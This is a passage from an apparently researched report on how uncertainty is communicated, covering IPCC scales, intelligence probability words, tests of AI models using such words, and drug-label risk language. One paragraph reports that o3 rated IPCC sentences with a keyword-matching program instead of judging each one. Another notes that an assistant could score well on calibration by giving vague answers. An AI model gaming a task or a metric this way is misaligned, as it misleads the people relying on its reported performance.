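| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
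| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "Likely" means a probability of at least about 66%, with no upper limit. When the evidence supports a more exact range, such as 90% to 95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give the figures instead of the words.

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, then rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Stronger evidence or greater agreement should raise confidence, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, and two teams could reasonably give the same evidence different levels. Authors must describe in the chapter how they reached their rating.

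A coin toss illustrates why it is useful to have separate scales for likelihood and confidence. If you have tossed a coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads, you can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. If you are handed an odd-looking coin, you might also say 50%, but only because you have no idea which way it is weighted. Under the IPCC's rules, authors can use "about as likely as not" for the first coin but must not use it for the second, and should instead report that they have little evidence.

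Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who know only whether something will rise or fall to give a confidence level. Authors who can estimate a range should give its probability where possible. When the support for a finding is overwhelming, they can state it as fact, without qualifiers. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private estimate before discussion.

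### Decoding a sentence

The physical science report of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, gives a "very likely range" for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. The range runs from 2°C ("high confidence") to 5°C ("medium confidence").

"Very likely" means an assessed chance of at least 90% that the true figure is between 2°C and 5°C. The confidence labels describe the evidence behind each end of that range. The evidence was strong for ruling out a figure below 2°C and somewhat weaker for ruling out one above 5°C.

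A reader planning for the worst case can't tell from the sentence how much of the remaining 10% lies above the range and how much lies below it. "Medium confidence" might also mean that the chance of more than 5°C could be well above what the range implies. The reader can't work out how much higher, because the IPCC has deliberately given confidence no numerical meaning.

The same report gives a narrower "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Authors can often be more certain of a claim by making it less precise, so a disclosure is hard to interpret unless it specifies both the claim and its probability.

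### How readers interpret the words

David Budescu, a psychologist, and his colleagues tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability words as its table defines them. In an experiment published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences from the fourth assessment and estimated the probability that the writers meant. Some saw only the words, others could consult the table, and another group saw the numerical range printed beside the word in the sentence.

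People's estimates were too close to 50%, even when they had the table. They read "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70%, for instance, expects such statements to be wrong three times in ten, while the IPCC's definition allows at most one in ten.

Printing the numerical range beside the word brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings and to one another. It also helped people distinguish between terms such as "likely" and "very likely".

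The team repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. In all 25 samples, readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended when the table was separate, and came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers were in the sentence. Including the numbers also made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters for the IPCC, whose reports go to 195 governments, and for AI assistants that answer in dozens of languages.

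These experiments measured how people interpreted a sentence, not how they acted on it, so they don't show that the numbers improve decisions. The road-salting experiments on weather forecasts are better evidence of that. Even with the official range in front of them, many readers gave an estimate outside it, perhaps because they were reporting how likely they thought the event was rather than what the word was meant to convey. Budescu's team found that interpretations in its US samples varied with people's views on climate change.

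Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers also interpret these words according to how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a light shower and another for a flood. A table of definitions cannot prevent this, but a number in the sentence gives the reader a specific value to refer to.

The IPCC does not normally follow Budescu's suggestion. Its summaries for policymakers define the terms in a footnote, which is similar to the format that worked poorly in the experiments. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be a help page that defines "likely", which few users would open. OpenAI prefers conversational hedges such as "I think", which no table defines at all.

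### How authors use the scales

In 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures after critics found errors in the fourth assessment. The reviewers sharply criticized the summary of the report on climate impacts. They found that authors had expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence, and could do so partly because the statements were too vague to refute.

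That summary gave high confidence to the claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. "Could" and "up to" make this almost impossible to disprove, since a fall of 5%, or no fall at all, would fit. High confidence in such a claim is easy to justify, but readers are likely to remember the 50%.

The council recommended that authors use probabilities only when the outcome is well defined and there is enough evidence, and that they explain the basis for each probability. The 2010 guidance includes much of this advice. It calls for findings that are general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they "lose substantive meaning".

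An AI developer could improve its calibration figures by making its assistant's answers vague. An assistant that replies "some patients may have side effects" can state 99% confidence and be right 99% of the time. It would score better than an assistant that gives the far more useful answer of naming the side effect and its frequency. A test of stated confidence therefore has to specify the question and how exact the answer must be.

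The 2010 rules did not end the confusion between the two scales. Katharine Mach, who helped write them, led a 2017 analysis of the fifth assessment. It found that author teams had interpreted the relationship between confidence and likelihood differently, often without explaining how. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), studied the three special reports that followed and notes that critics still found the scales unevenly applied and the distinctions between them unclear. When the fifth assessment's report on impacts came out, Future Earth's *Medium confusion* made a similar complaint about the language, but credited Schneider with much of the long effort to standardize it.

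The 2010 guidance is part of the trouble. In one place, it reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. In another, it lets authors omit the confidence level if it is high or very high, which implies that likelihood terms can also be used with lower confidence. A reader who sees "likely" on its own is supposed to infer that the evidence is strong, but nothing in the sentence indicates this.

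The unevenness has a reasonable defense. Physical scientists can run a climate model many times and count how often a result appears, but researchers on climate policy have to judge how governments and markets will behave, and often cannot honestly assign a probability. Requiring a number for every finding would make the reports look more uniform without making them more informative. This defense doesn't answer the criticism about transparency, because a team that departs from the common practice can still explain what it did.

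### Guidance for the seventh assessment

For its seventh assessment, the IPCC does not seem to have replaced the 2010 guidance. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for a February workshop on assessment methods, still refers to that guidance as the basis for confidence statements. The workshop's organizers wrote the paper, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

The organizers suggest that the guidance could borrow from GRADE, a framework that medical researchers use to rate how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Reviewers using GRADE consider five problems: bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses a slightly different question, imprecise estimates, and a tendency for some results to go unpublished. A similar list would make it easier to see why one team chose "medium confidence" and another "high", though reviewers would still have to judge how serious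 each problem was.

Any change may come too late for some chapters. The first draft of the physical science report was open for expert review from August 10 to October 2, 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments have failed six times to agree on when to publish the assessment, most recently in Ethiopia in October.

Other bodies have followed the IPCC's example. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, has its own defined vocabulary for uncertainty (Kause, 2022).

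### Why few IPCC statements can be scored

Scientists cannot measure equilibrium climate sensitivity directly, because carbon dioxide would have to double and hold steady for centuries while the oceans warmed. They can narrow the estimate with more research, but they will have no observed outcome to compare it with, unlike forecasters, who can check a rain forecast against a gauge.

Statements about causes are no easier to check. The 2021 report describes human influence as "very likely" the main driver of glacier retreat since the 1990s. That retreat has already happened, so no future event will show whether the judgment was right.

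Some projections do have a date. In the same report, global warming was "very likely" to exceed 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040 if emissions were very high, "likely" if they were intermediate and "more likely than not" if they were low. Emissions will follow only one path, which may not match any of the three. The report also measures warming as a 20-year average, so it will take even longer to find out whether warming has exceeded 1.5°C.

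The confidence scale raises a different problem because labels such as "high confidence" have no probability attached. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used 8,094 sentences from the sixth assessment that end in a confidence label. Those sentences can't have Brier scores, even if every one is eventually settled. Someone could still test the scale's resolution, though not its calibration, by checking whether later research overturned fewer "high confidence" findings than "medium confidence" ones.

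The IPCC's scales therefore show how to define words, and offer almost no record of whether experts who use the words are well calibrated.

### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts also write about uncertain events in words, and some of their forecasts resolve soon enough to check.

In 1951, US analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had helped write the estimate, later learned that a State Department official had taken this to mean a fairly low chance. Kent had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

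Kent described the episode in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* and proposed a scale on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted because they thought numbers gave false precision to judgments that were matters of language and feel. Official scales eventually followed. The US scale is in a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and British analysts use one called the Probability Yardstick.

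| Scale | "Likely" or "probable" | Next stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 63–87% | 87–99% ("almost certain") |
| IPCC, 2010 | 66–100% | 90–100% ("very likely") |
| US intelligence, 2015 | 55–80% | 80–95% ("very likely") |
| UK intelligence | 55–75% | 80–90% ("highly likely") |

US intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". At 85%, the analysts' term is "very likely" and the IPCC's is "likely". An institution can fix the meaning of a word for its own use, but ordinary English has no single meaning of "likely" that a standard could adopt. Language models learn from text by all these writers and by millions of people who follow no scale, so a developer that wanted its assistant to use "likely" consistently would have to choose a scale and train the assistant to follow it.

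The intelligence scales also make overcautious language easier to catch. Suppose an assistant labels 100 answers "likely" and 98 turn out to be right. This is acceptable under the IPCC's definition, in which "likely" covers 66% to 100%. Under the British definition, the assistant was far too cautious and should have said "almost certain". The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 78% has to choose between the range above and the range below.

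The US directive separates confidence from likelihood to prevent confusion between them. Analysts may rate their confidence in a judgment, meaning the strength of its basis, but must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The sentence about climate sensitivity would break this rule. Separating the two helps only if readers know the difference. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim that the lab theory was improbable, when the agency was leaning toward it on weak evidence.

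#### Scoring the forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defense research agency, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, compared 1,514 forecasts that analysts had made in Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Each forecast had a probability.

The forecasts were well calibrated and separated events that happened from events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy. AI models, by contrast, tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. Analysts may have reason to be cautious, since being confident and wrong can hurt a career more than being hedged and right can help it.

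But few of their probabilities were between 40% and 60%, so they had not simply avoided commitment by answering "fifty-fifty". Mandel and Barnes also showed that relabeling each forecast with a probability further from 50% would remove much of the underconfidence.

These results come from one country's analysts, whose managers were interested in measuring accuracy, and other agencies might do worse. But the results show that expert judgment about complicated events is not too subtle to score. People may still disagree about whether an event has occurred when a forecast refers to something like "increased tension", which is another reason to insist on well-defined claims.

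### Can AI models use the words correctly?

An assistant that follows a probability scale has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and then pick the word that fits. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the second step on its own. They gave nine models a list of 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer, and asked them to choose the best fit from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. The models also had to rate the prediction's certainty on a seven-step scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

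The score, from 0 to 1, measures whether a model keeps its words in order. A model loses points if it calls a 65% chance "likely" and a 75% chance "unlikely", or if it never uses some of the words. On likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and gave the same word every time it was given the same list. A Qwen model was next with 0.78, and the rest, mostly small open models, scored lower.

A model can rank likelihood words in the right order without using them with their official meanings, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with published ranges, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4's words were off by 8 percentage points on average. The weaker models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose words that overstated the likelihood.

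On the second scale, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model passed 0.40. Most models stuck to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test was partly responsible for the low scores, because the estimates in each list were always fairly close together. For an event with a 50% chance, the typical spread was about 7 percentage points in the most scattered lists and less than 2 in the tightest, whereas estimates scattered evenly from 0% to 100% would have a spread of about 29. Calling all of these lists "somewhat certain" was defensible, since nobody had told the models what spread should count as "highly uncertain" and there is no official table to consult.

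The scoring method also affected the results. The researchers ranked the lists by a setting in the formula that generated them, rather than by how scattered the estimates actually were. When they ranked by the actual scatter, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still well below its score for likelihood, so the models probably have more trouble with this kind of description. But the gap is smaller than the main result suggests.

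A few lines of ordinary code can turn a known probability into an IPCC word and would never put the words in the wrong order. Finding a trustworthy probability is harder. The test supplied the probability, so even GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is no evidence that "likely" has a fixed meaning in its own answers.

#### Guessing the experts' confidence

Lacombe and colleagues came closer to testing that harder step. They removed the confidence labels from 300 of the IPCC sentences and asked models to restore them, choosing among "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three educated people without expertise in climate science were right 36% of the time.

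The best model working from memory, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 48.7% right. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on thousands of other IPCC sentences got 53.7%. On average, most models overestimated the experts' confidence, mainly on sentences the experts had rated low or medium confidence, where expressing doubt honestly matters most.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning and 45% with a little. More reasoning lowered its accuracy to under 36%, and the maximum only returned it to its starting level. The model's guesses also became more overconfident as it began to reason for longer.

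The researchers ran a similar test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has classified, from "carcinogenic to humans" downward. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 66.9% of the time without reasoning and 62.4% with it. IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not the size of the danger, so they resemble the IPCC's confidence scale more than its likelihood scale. The public has trouble with this difference too, and there was widespread alarm when IARC put processed meat in its top category in 2015. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues blame the alarm largely on a failure to explain that the category does not measure how much the risk rises.

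With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the IPCC sentences rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly lack access to the right evidence. A simpler possibility, which they did not rule out, is that the searches turned up the same sentences with their labels attached, since the IPCC's reports are online. An assistant can reasonably copy an expert's rating when one exists, but that doesn't help with the many questions that no panel of experts has rated.

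Some labels are also easy to guess from a sentence's wording. Instead of rating 300 sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that searched for telltale words, for example rating a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely". The program assessed no evidence, yet it was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the three human volunteers.

The organizers of the IPCC's 2026 workshop list assigning confidence or likelihood ratings among the things that AI "cannot do", and attribute such limits to the way these systems work. The test results are weak evidence for this claim. They come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and from a task in which the models saw one sentence at a time, while the IPCC's authors had spent years with the literature behind each sentence. A fairer test would give a current model the same studies the IPCC's authors had, withhold the finished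 report, and compare its ratings with theirs.

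## What did drug labeling gain and lose by prescribing the disclosure?

IPCC authors choose which findings to label "likely" or "medium confidence", but drug manufacturers have much less choice about what they disclose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a prescription drug's label together with the drug and dictates what the label must cover. Doctors can therefore find any drug's known risks in the same place and know that a regulator has seen the evidence. Patients have gained less, since many misunderstand the information written for them, and two well-known warnings seem to have led some people to go without medicines they needed.

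### How a drug gets its label

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in clinical trials, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. It then sends the FDA the results and a draft label. FDA reviewers spend as much as a year on the data, according to Dartmouth Medical School (2009). The FDA approves the drug only if the trials show that it works for a particular use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency also has the final say over the label's wording.

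FDA rules also set the label's sections and their order. A boxed warning, the strongest kind, comes first if the drug needs one. The approved uses follow, then the doses, the patients who must not take the drug, other warnings and precautions, and the side effects seen in trials. An approved use specifies a condition and often a type of patient, and the company may promote the drug only for approved uses. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes and often do, as Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* (2026) explains.

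Trials with a few thousand patients can easily miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000. Manufacturers must therefore pass on reports of harm to the FDA after approval, and since 2007 the agency has been able to order label changes. On November 9, 2026, it ordered the makers of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and include Ozempic and Wegovy, to add a warning about a rare eye condition that can permanently damage sight. The first drug in the class had been on sale since 2005.

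The FDA also has warnings removed. In January 2026, it asked the makers of three GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to delete a warning about suicidal thoughts, after 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims showed no added risk, according to epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026). The versions sold for diabetes had never carried the warning, although Ozempic (for diabetes) and Wegovy (for weight loss) contain the same ingredient. Each label covers one product and its approved use, so drugs with the same ingredient can have different labels.

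This system's great strength is that a regulator examines the evidence before the public sees the claim. In the Pieces and Workado cases, the authorities questioned accuracy figures only after the companies had advertised them. But Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, complained in 2009 that information often "gets lost between FDA review and the approved label". Their example was the sleeping pill Lunesta. Readers of its label could learn that it worked better than a placebo, but only the FDA's long internal review showed that, in the largest trial, people taking it fell asleep an average of 15 minutes sooner.

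### What patients understand by "common" and "rare"

European patients get a leaflet in every medicine pack. In 1998, the European Commission recommended five terms for how often side effects occur. An international working group had proposed the terms three years earlier without testing them on readers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomized trials that compared the terms with numbers. The last column of the table shows how much higher people estimated the risk when they read a term instead of a number.

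| Term | Share of patients affected | Extra risk perceived with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 points |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01% | No pooled figure |

Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor, who ran most of these trials, warned in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) that the terms led to "gross overestimation of risk". They based this on four studies with more than 750 people, and advised against using the terms in leaflets. In an experiment they reported in *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (2003), only 7 of 180 people gave an estimate inside the official range.

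Those participants were imagining that a doctor had prescribed them a drug. Knapp, Raynor and Berry recruited 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, at heart clinics in Leeds for their 2004 paper, *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*. Half read about constipation, which affects 2.5% of users, and half about pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation that affects 0.04%. Within each half, some patients saw the official word and others the number. All then estimated their own chance of getting the side effect.

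| Side effect | True frequency | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated their risk at 180 times the top of the official range for that word. (The paper misprints this as 18.) Patients given the risk as a number did much better, but still overestimated the risk of constipation threefold and of pancreatitis fiftyfold. Some may have thought they were more vulnerable than the average patient, and people asked for a percentage seldom think of answering with one as small as 0.04%.

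Readers of IPCC reports also give estimates too close to 50%. Four of the five European bands lie below 10%, so the same tendency pushes nearly every estimate upward. The words make this worse, because hardly anyone would call something that happens to one person in forty "common". In a survey of 1,003 English adults cited in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 81% thought a "common" mild side effect affected more than one person in ten, which is the official meaning of "very common".

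Other words would probably do no better. Büchter and colleagues mention a study in which patients took even "almost never" to mean about 10%. A developer that described its assistant's errors as "rare" would leave users to guess whether it meant one answer in 10,000 or one in five.

European guidance now recommends printing the word and the number together, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". This is better than the word alone, as it was in the IPCC experiments, but seems worse than the number alone, because the word may pull readers' estimates away from the number. In a trial with 339 people, adding the words to the numbers raised participants' estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, though only four of the increases were statistically significant.

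These misreadings could affect treatment. In the pooled trials, people who saw numbers were more willing to take the drug. For common side effects, the difference was about one point on a six-point scale. But nearly all of those participants were imagining the illness, and all answered immediately after reading. Among the real statin patients, the word "common" made people more likely to say the information would affect their decision, while "rare" made no clear difference.

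The way a leaflet presents side effects can even change how people feel. In another trial that Yang and colleagues describe, every participant took a placebo. Of those who read the standard side-effect information, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version, which emphasized the people who would not get a side effect.

### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin, with their colleague Gilbert Welch, designed a one-page alternative to the small print in US drug advertisements, which they described in *The Drug Facts Box* (2007). The box is a table that gives numbers for the benefits and side effects in people who took the drug and in people who took a placebo or another drug. Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine, reported that they first tested a version limited to benefits, using disguised advertisements for three real drugs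 and figures from the trials behind the drugs' approval.

Two randomized trials followed, published in 2009. One compared two heartburn drugs with 231 participants, and the other compared two drugs for preventing heart disease with 219, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. Participants were aged 35 to 70, and all received printed advertisements for both drugs in their trial. One group's advertisements had a facts box, and the other's had the usual "brief summary", a block of dense text about risks. Participants mailed back their answers.

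In the heart trial, 72% of participants with the box correctly stated how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Dartmouth Medicine also reported that 65% of the group without the box overestimated this benefit at least tenfold. If a drug lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, someone who overestimates the benefit tenfold believes it prevents a heart attack in one patient in five instead of one in fifty. HCPLive quotes the researchers' summary that most people without the data chose the wrong drug, while most people with it chose the right one.

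To correct the mistake about benefit, readers needed to know how well the drug worked and what would have happened without it. Even a complete list of possible side effects could not have told them that. The trials measured understanding and hypothetical choices, so they don't show that the box would improve anyone's health. But its effect on understanding was very large for a single sheet of paper.

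The researchers wanted FDA staff to write the boxes and keep them up to date, according to MM+M (2009), a trade magazine for drug marketers. The FDA would then have had to summarize the evidence for thousands of drugs, often from trials that used different measures of success. The researchers presented their results to the FDA's risk communication advisory committee in February 2009. Congress took up the idea in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which gave HHS a year to report on whether such summaries would improve decisions but left it free to conclude that the evidence was not yet good enough. HHS replied in 2011 that it needed more time for research, and no requirement followed.

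### The FDA's one-page proposal

The FDA has since pursued its own one-page document. Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule* recounts that the agency first proposed compulsory leaflets for prescription drugs in 1980, but the Reagan administration withdrew the rule. The FDA now requires longer leaflets, called Medication Guides, for drugs with serious risks. Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 185 guides that found they averaged 1,923 words and rated only one suitable for patients. The 449 patients in the same study scored an average of 52.7% on questions about what they had read, and those with low literacy scored about 24 points lower than the others.

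In a national survey, 87% of patients who remembered receiving a guide rated it about average or better for ease of understanding. Yet in 66 assessments that companies had submitted to the FDA, patients knew the main risk 64% of the time on average. A regulator that relied only on patients' opinions of the guides would have concluded that they worked.

In May 2023, the FDA proposed replacing the guides with a single page called Patient Medication Information. The proposal, *Medication Guides*, describes a standard format and content for the page, which manufacturers would write and the FDA would approve. It would cover prescription drugs that people take outside hospital. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) gave July 2026 as the target for a final rule. No final rule appeared that month, but on August 14, 2026, HHS moved the proposal to the "final rule stage", as Craven (2026) reported in *This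 Week at FDA*. In October, Yang and colleagues still called the rule "proposed".

A shorter page should help. In a randomized study of 1,397 adults, readers understood the information better from two one-page designs than from a four-page guide, but they were no better at using it to make a decision. HHS describes the new document as clear, concise and consistent, but doesn't mention figures on how well the drug works. Without them, the page would lack what made the drug facts box so effective.

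Prescribing a format can also lock in a bad one. Testers in Europe gave 20 people a leaflet in the European Commission's recommended design and asked about 15 key points. The target was for at least 16 people to get each point right. The official design met this target on three points, and a design by information specialists met it on eight.

The FDA tests labels on readers when a drug will be sold without a prescription. For naloxone, a treatment for opioid overdose, it set targets in advance and tested the label on 710 people. While 98% understood that they should give the first dose, only 81% got the whole sequence of checking for an overdose, giving the drug and calling the emergency services right. Averaging the scores for the separate steps would have hidden the most important failure, which was that 19% got at least one part of the sequence wrong.

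Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of official rules and formats for medicine information. They found good evidence that better design helps people find information and that people judge risk more accurately when it is given in numbers. None of the studies directly showed fewer medication errors or less harm to patients.

### The 1995 pill alert

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors and the public that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried about twice the blood clot risk of older brands. News reports and letters to doctors put the increase at 100%. According to Büchter and colleagues, the absolute increase was about 0.014 percentage points.

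If an increase of 0.014 percentage points doubles a risk, the original risk must also have been 0.014%.

| | Older pills | Newer pills |
|---|---|---|
| Clots per 100,000 women a year | 14 | 28 |
| Women without a clot | 99.986% | 99.972% |
| Risk compared with older pills | Same | 100% higher |

There would be one extra clot for about every 7,000 women who took a newer pill for a year. All three rows of the table are accurate, but most women heard only the last. "Double the risk" could also describe a rise from 20% to 40%, which would be a good reason to stop taking the pill at once.

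Officials advised women to finish the month's pills and then see a doctor, but many stopped immediately. A later report estimated that the alert led to 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions, according to The Independent. Switching a million women from newer to older pills would have prevented about 140 clots a year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill.

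The size of the panic is less certain than these figures suggest. The Independent wrote that an abortion provider had reported 41% of women giving up the pill at once, but women who had stopped and become pregnant were more likely to be among its clients. *The impact of the October 1995 pill scare* used prescription records from 100 general practices and found that the share of women on any pill was only 3.5% lower after six months, so most had evidently changed brands. Both findings can be right, because a 3.5% fall among a million pill users would still be 35,000 women.

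The alert was also broadly correct. The Chief Medical Officer defended it in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare* by pointing to three independent studies. Later research confirmed the difference between the pills, and there were fewer clots than expected after women switched, as Hollander reports in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*. *Ischemic Stroke in Women* cites a more recent pooled estimate that the risk is 1.7 times that of the older pills. The committee had good reason to publish, but it needed to give the two risks as well as their ratio.

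AI developers face the opposite temptation because they have improvements to announce. They can truthfully claim "half as many errors" whether the error rate fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. In the second case, a user would still get a wrong answer one time in five.

### The warning on antidepressants

The FDA first warned in 2003 that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts in children. A boxed warning for patients under 18 followed in 2005, and in 2007 the agency extended it to people under 25. The evidence came from placebo-controlled trials with about 4,400 young patients. Around 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, stresses that none of the patients died by suicide.

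The first boxed warning gave both percentages, so it didn't repeat the pill alert's mistake. But it described the danger of taking the drug more prominently than the danger of leaving depression untreated. When the FDA extended the warning in 2007, it added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, an unusual step according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*.

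By then, doctors had changed their behavior. New diagnoses of depression in children had been rising for years, but after the warning they fell sharply, and primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer cases, according to The Hospitalist. In 2014, the psychiatrist Richard Friedman cited this fall and a rise in poisonings with psychiatric drugs when he called on the FDA to remove the warning. Commenting to MDedge on a later study by others, the psychiatrist Roger McIntyre thought the data linked the warning to worse care and more suicidality.

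The Cato Institute goes further and argues that the warning increased youth suicide. It points out that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 14 has tripled since 2001–2005, the period just before the boxed warning took full effect.

It is much harder to show that the warning caused this rise than that it reduced treatment. The FDA warned the whole country at once, which left no similar group of unwarned young people for comparison. Much else changed in young people's lives over the same two decades. The suicide rate also kept rising after doctors began prescribing antidepressants to adolescents more often again, which one would not expect if a lack of treatment were the main cause. Poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, because some are accidents and many attempts involve other methods.

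The original trials also cannot show whether the drugs prevent or cause deaths, because they were far too small. They were large enough to detect an increase in suicidal thoughts, but with no suicides among 4,400 patients, the true suicide rate could still have been as high as about 7 in 10,000 over trials that mostly lasted a few months. That is several times the usual yearly rate for American teenagers.

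The FDA considered the possible link between fewer antidepressant prescriptions and more suicides unresolved and said it would monitor the question, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA May Revisit Antidepressant “Black Box” Suicidality Warning*. The agency has kept the boxed warning, which Kaiser Permanente still described as current in July 2026. But its advisers have since weighed the potential harm of warnings more openly. When epilepsy drugs showed signs of a similar risk, a panel agreed that the risk was real but opposed a boxed warning because it might do more harm than good, Pink Sheet reported.

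The effect of a warning on an AI assistant's medical answers likewise depends on how people respond to it. The warning helps if it leads a worried parent to call a doctor, but a parent who has no doctor to call and does nothing may be worse off than if they had followed a fairly reliable answer.

### A stable drug and a changing assistant

Drug labeling depends heavily on the product staying the same. A statin tablet made today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trials, so the trial results still apply to it. AI assistants change within months. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.3 to the GPT-6 series during 2026. A regulator that took as long as the FDA can take to review a drug might approve accuracy figures for a model that hardly anyone still used.

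The approved use matters just as much, because it determines whom a percentage refers to. "Constipation affects 2.5% of people who take this medicine" describes patients with a known condition who take a known dose. A general assistant has no approved use, and its error rate depends on what people ask it. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of travel questions wrong and 20% of questions about drug interactions. If nine in ten questions are about travel and the rest are about drug interactions, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If users start asking about both equally often, the rate rises to 11%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Separate figures by subject would remain correct after such a shift, whereas a single figure on a label would soon mislead.

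Doctors who prescribe a drug for an unapproved use can at least draw on their training and the label's information about doses and side effects, but people who ask a chatbot about a rash usually have no professional to help them judge the answer.

Reports of harm are also less useful for assistants than for drugs. A patient who suddenly loses sight in one eye will see a doctor, who may connect it with a new drug, whereas someone who gets a plausible but wrong date from an assistant may never find out. User complaints would therefore miss many of the most convincing errors, and a developer would have to look for those by checking a sample of answers.

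Assistants are much quicker and cheaper to test than drugs. A developer can put thousands of questions to a new version overnight, whereas the eye warning for GLP-1 drugs came 21 years after the first one went on sale. Frequent updates therefore don't make a performance record impossible, but they are a reason to repeat the tests. The tester would need to keep some questions private, as ConfidenceBench did.

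Other features of drug labeling don't require a stable product. A regulator could set the order in which developers present their results, require them to give the number of cases behind each percentage, and test the page on ordinary readers before adopting it.

AI tools that do a single task are better suited to drug-style labeling. A sepsis risk score has a defined purpose and a known group of patients, and a hospital can keep the same version for years. The HTI-1 rule's list of items for such tools already closely resembles a drug label. But even an excellent label only records performance, and drug labeling offers no model for expressing confidence in an individual answer.

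## Do people use AI answers better when uncertainty is shown?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence is thin. In one large experiment, people who saw hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" got more medical questions right. In other experiments, percentages, highlighted words and warning labels mostly changed how much people trusted an assistant, with little sign of better decisions.

### Appropriate reliance

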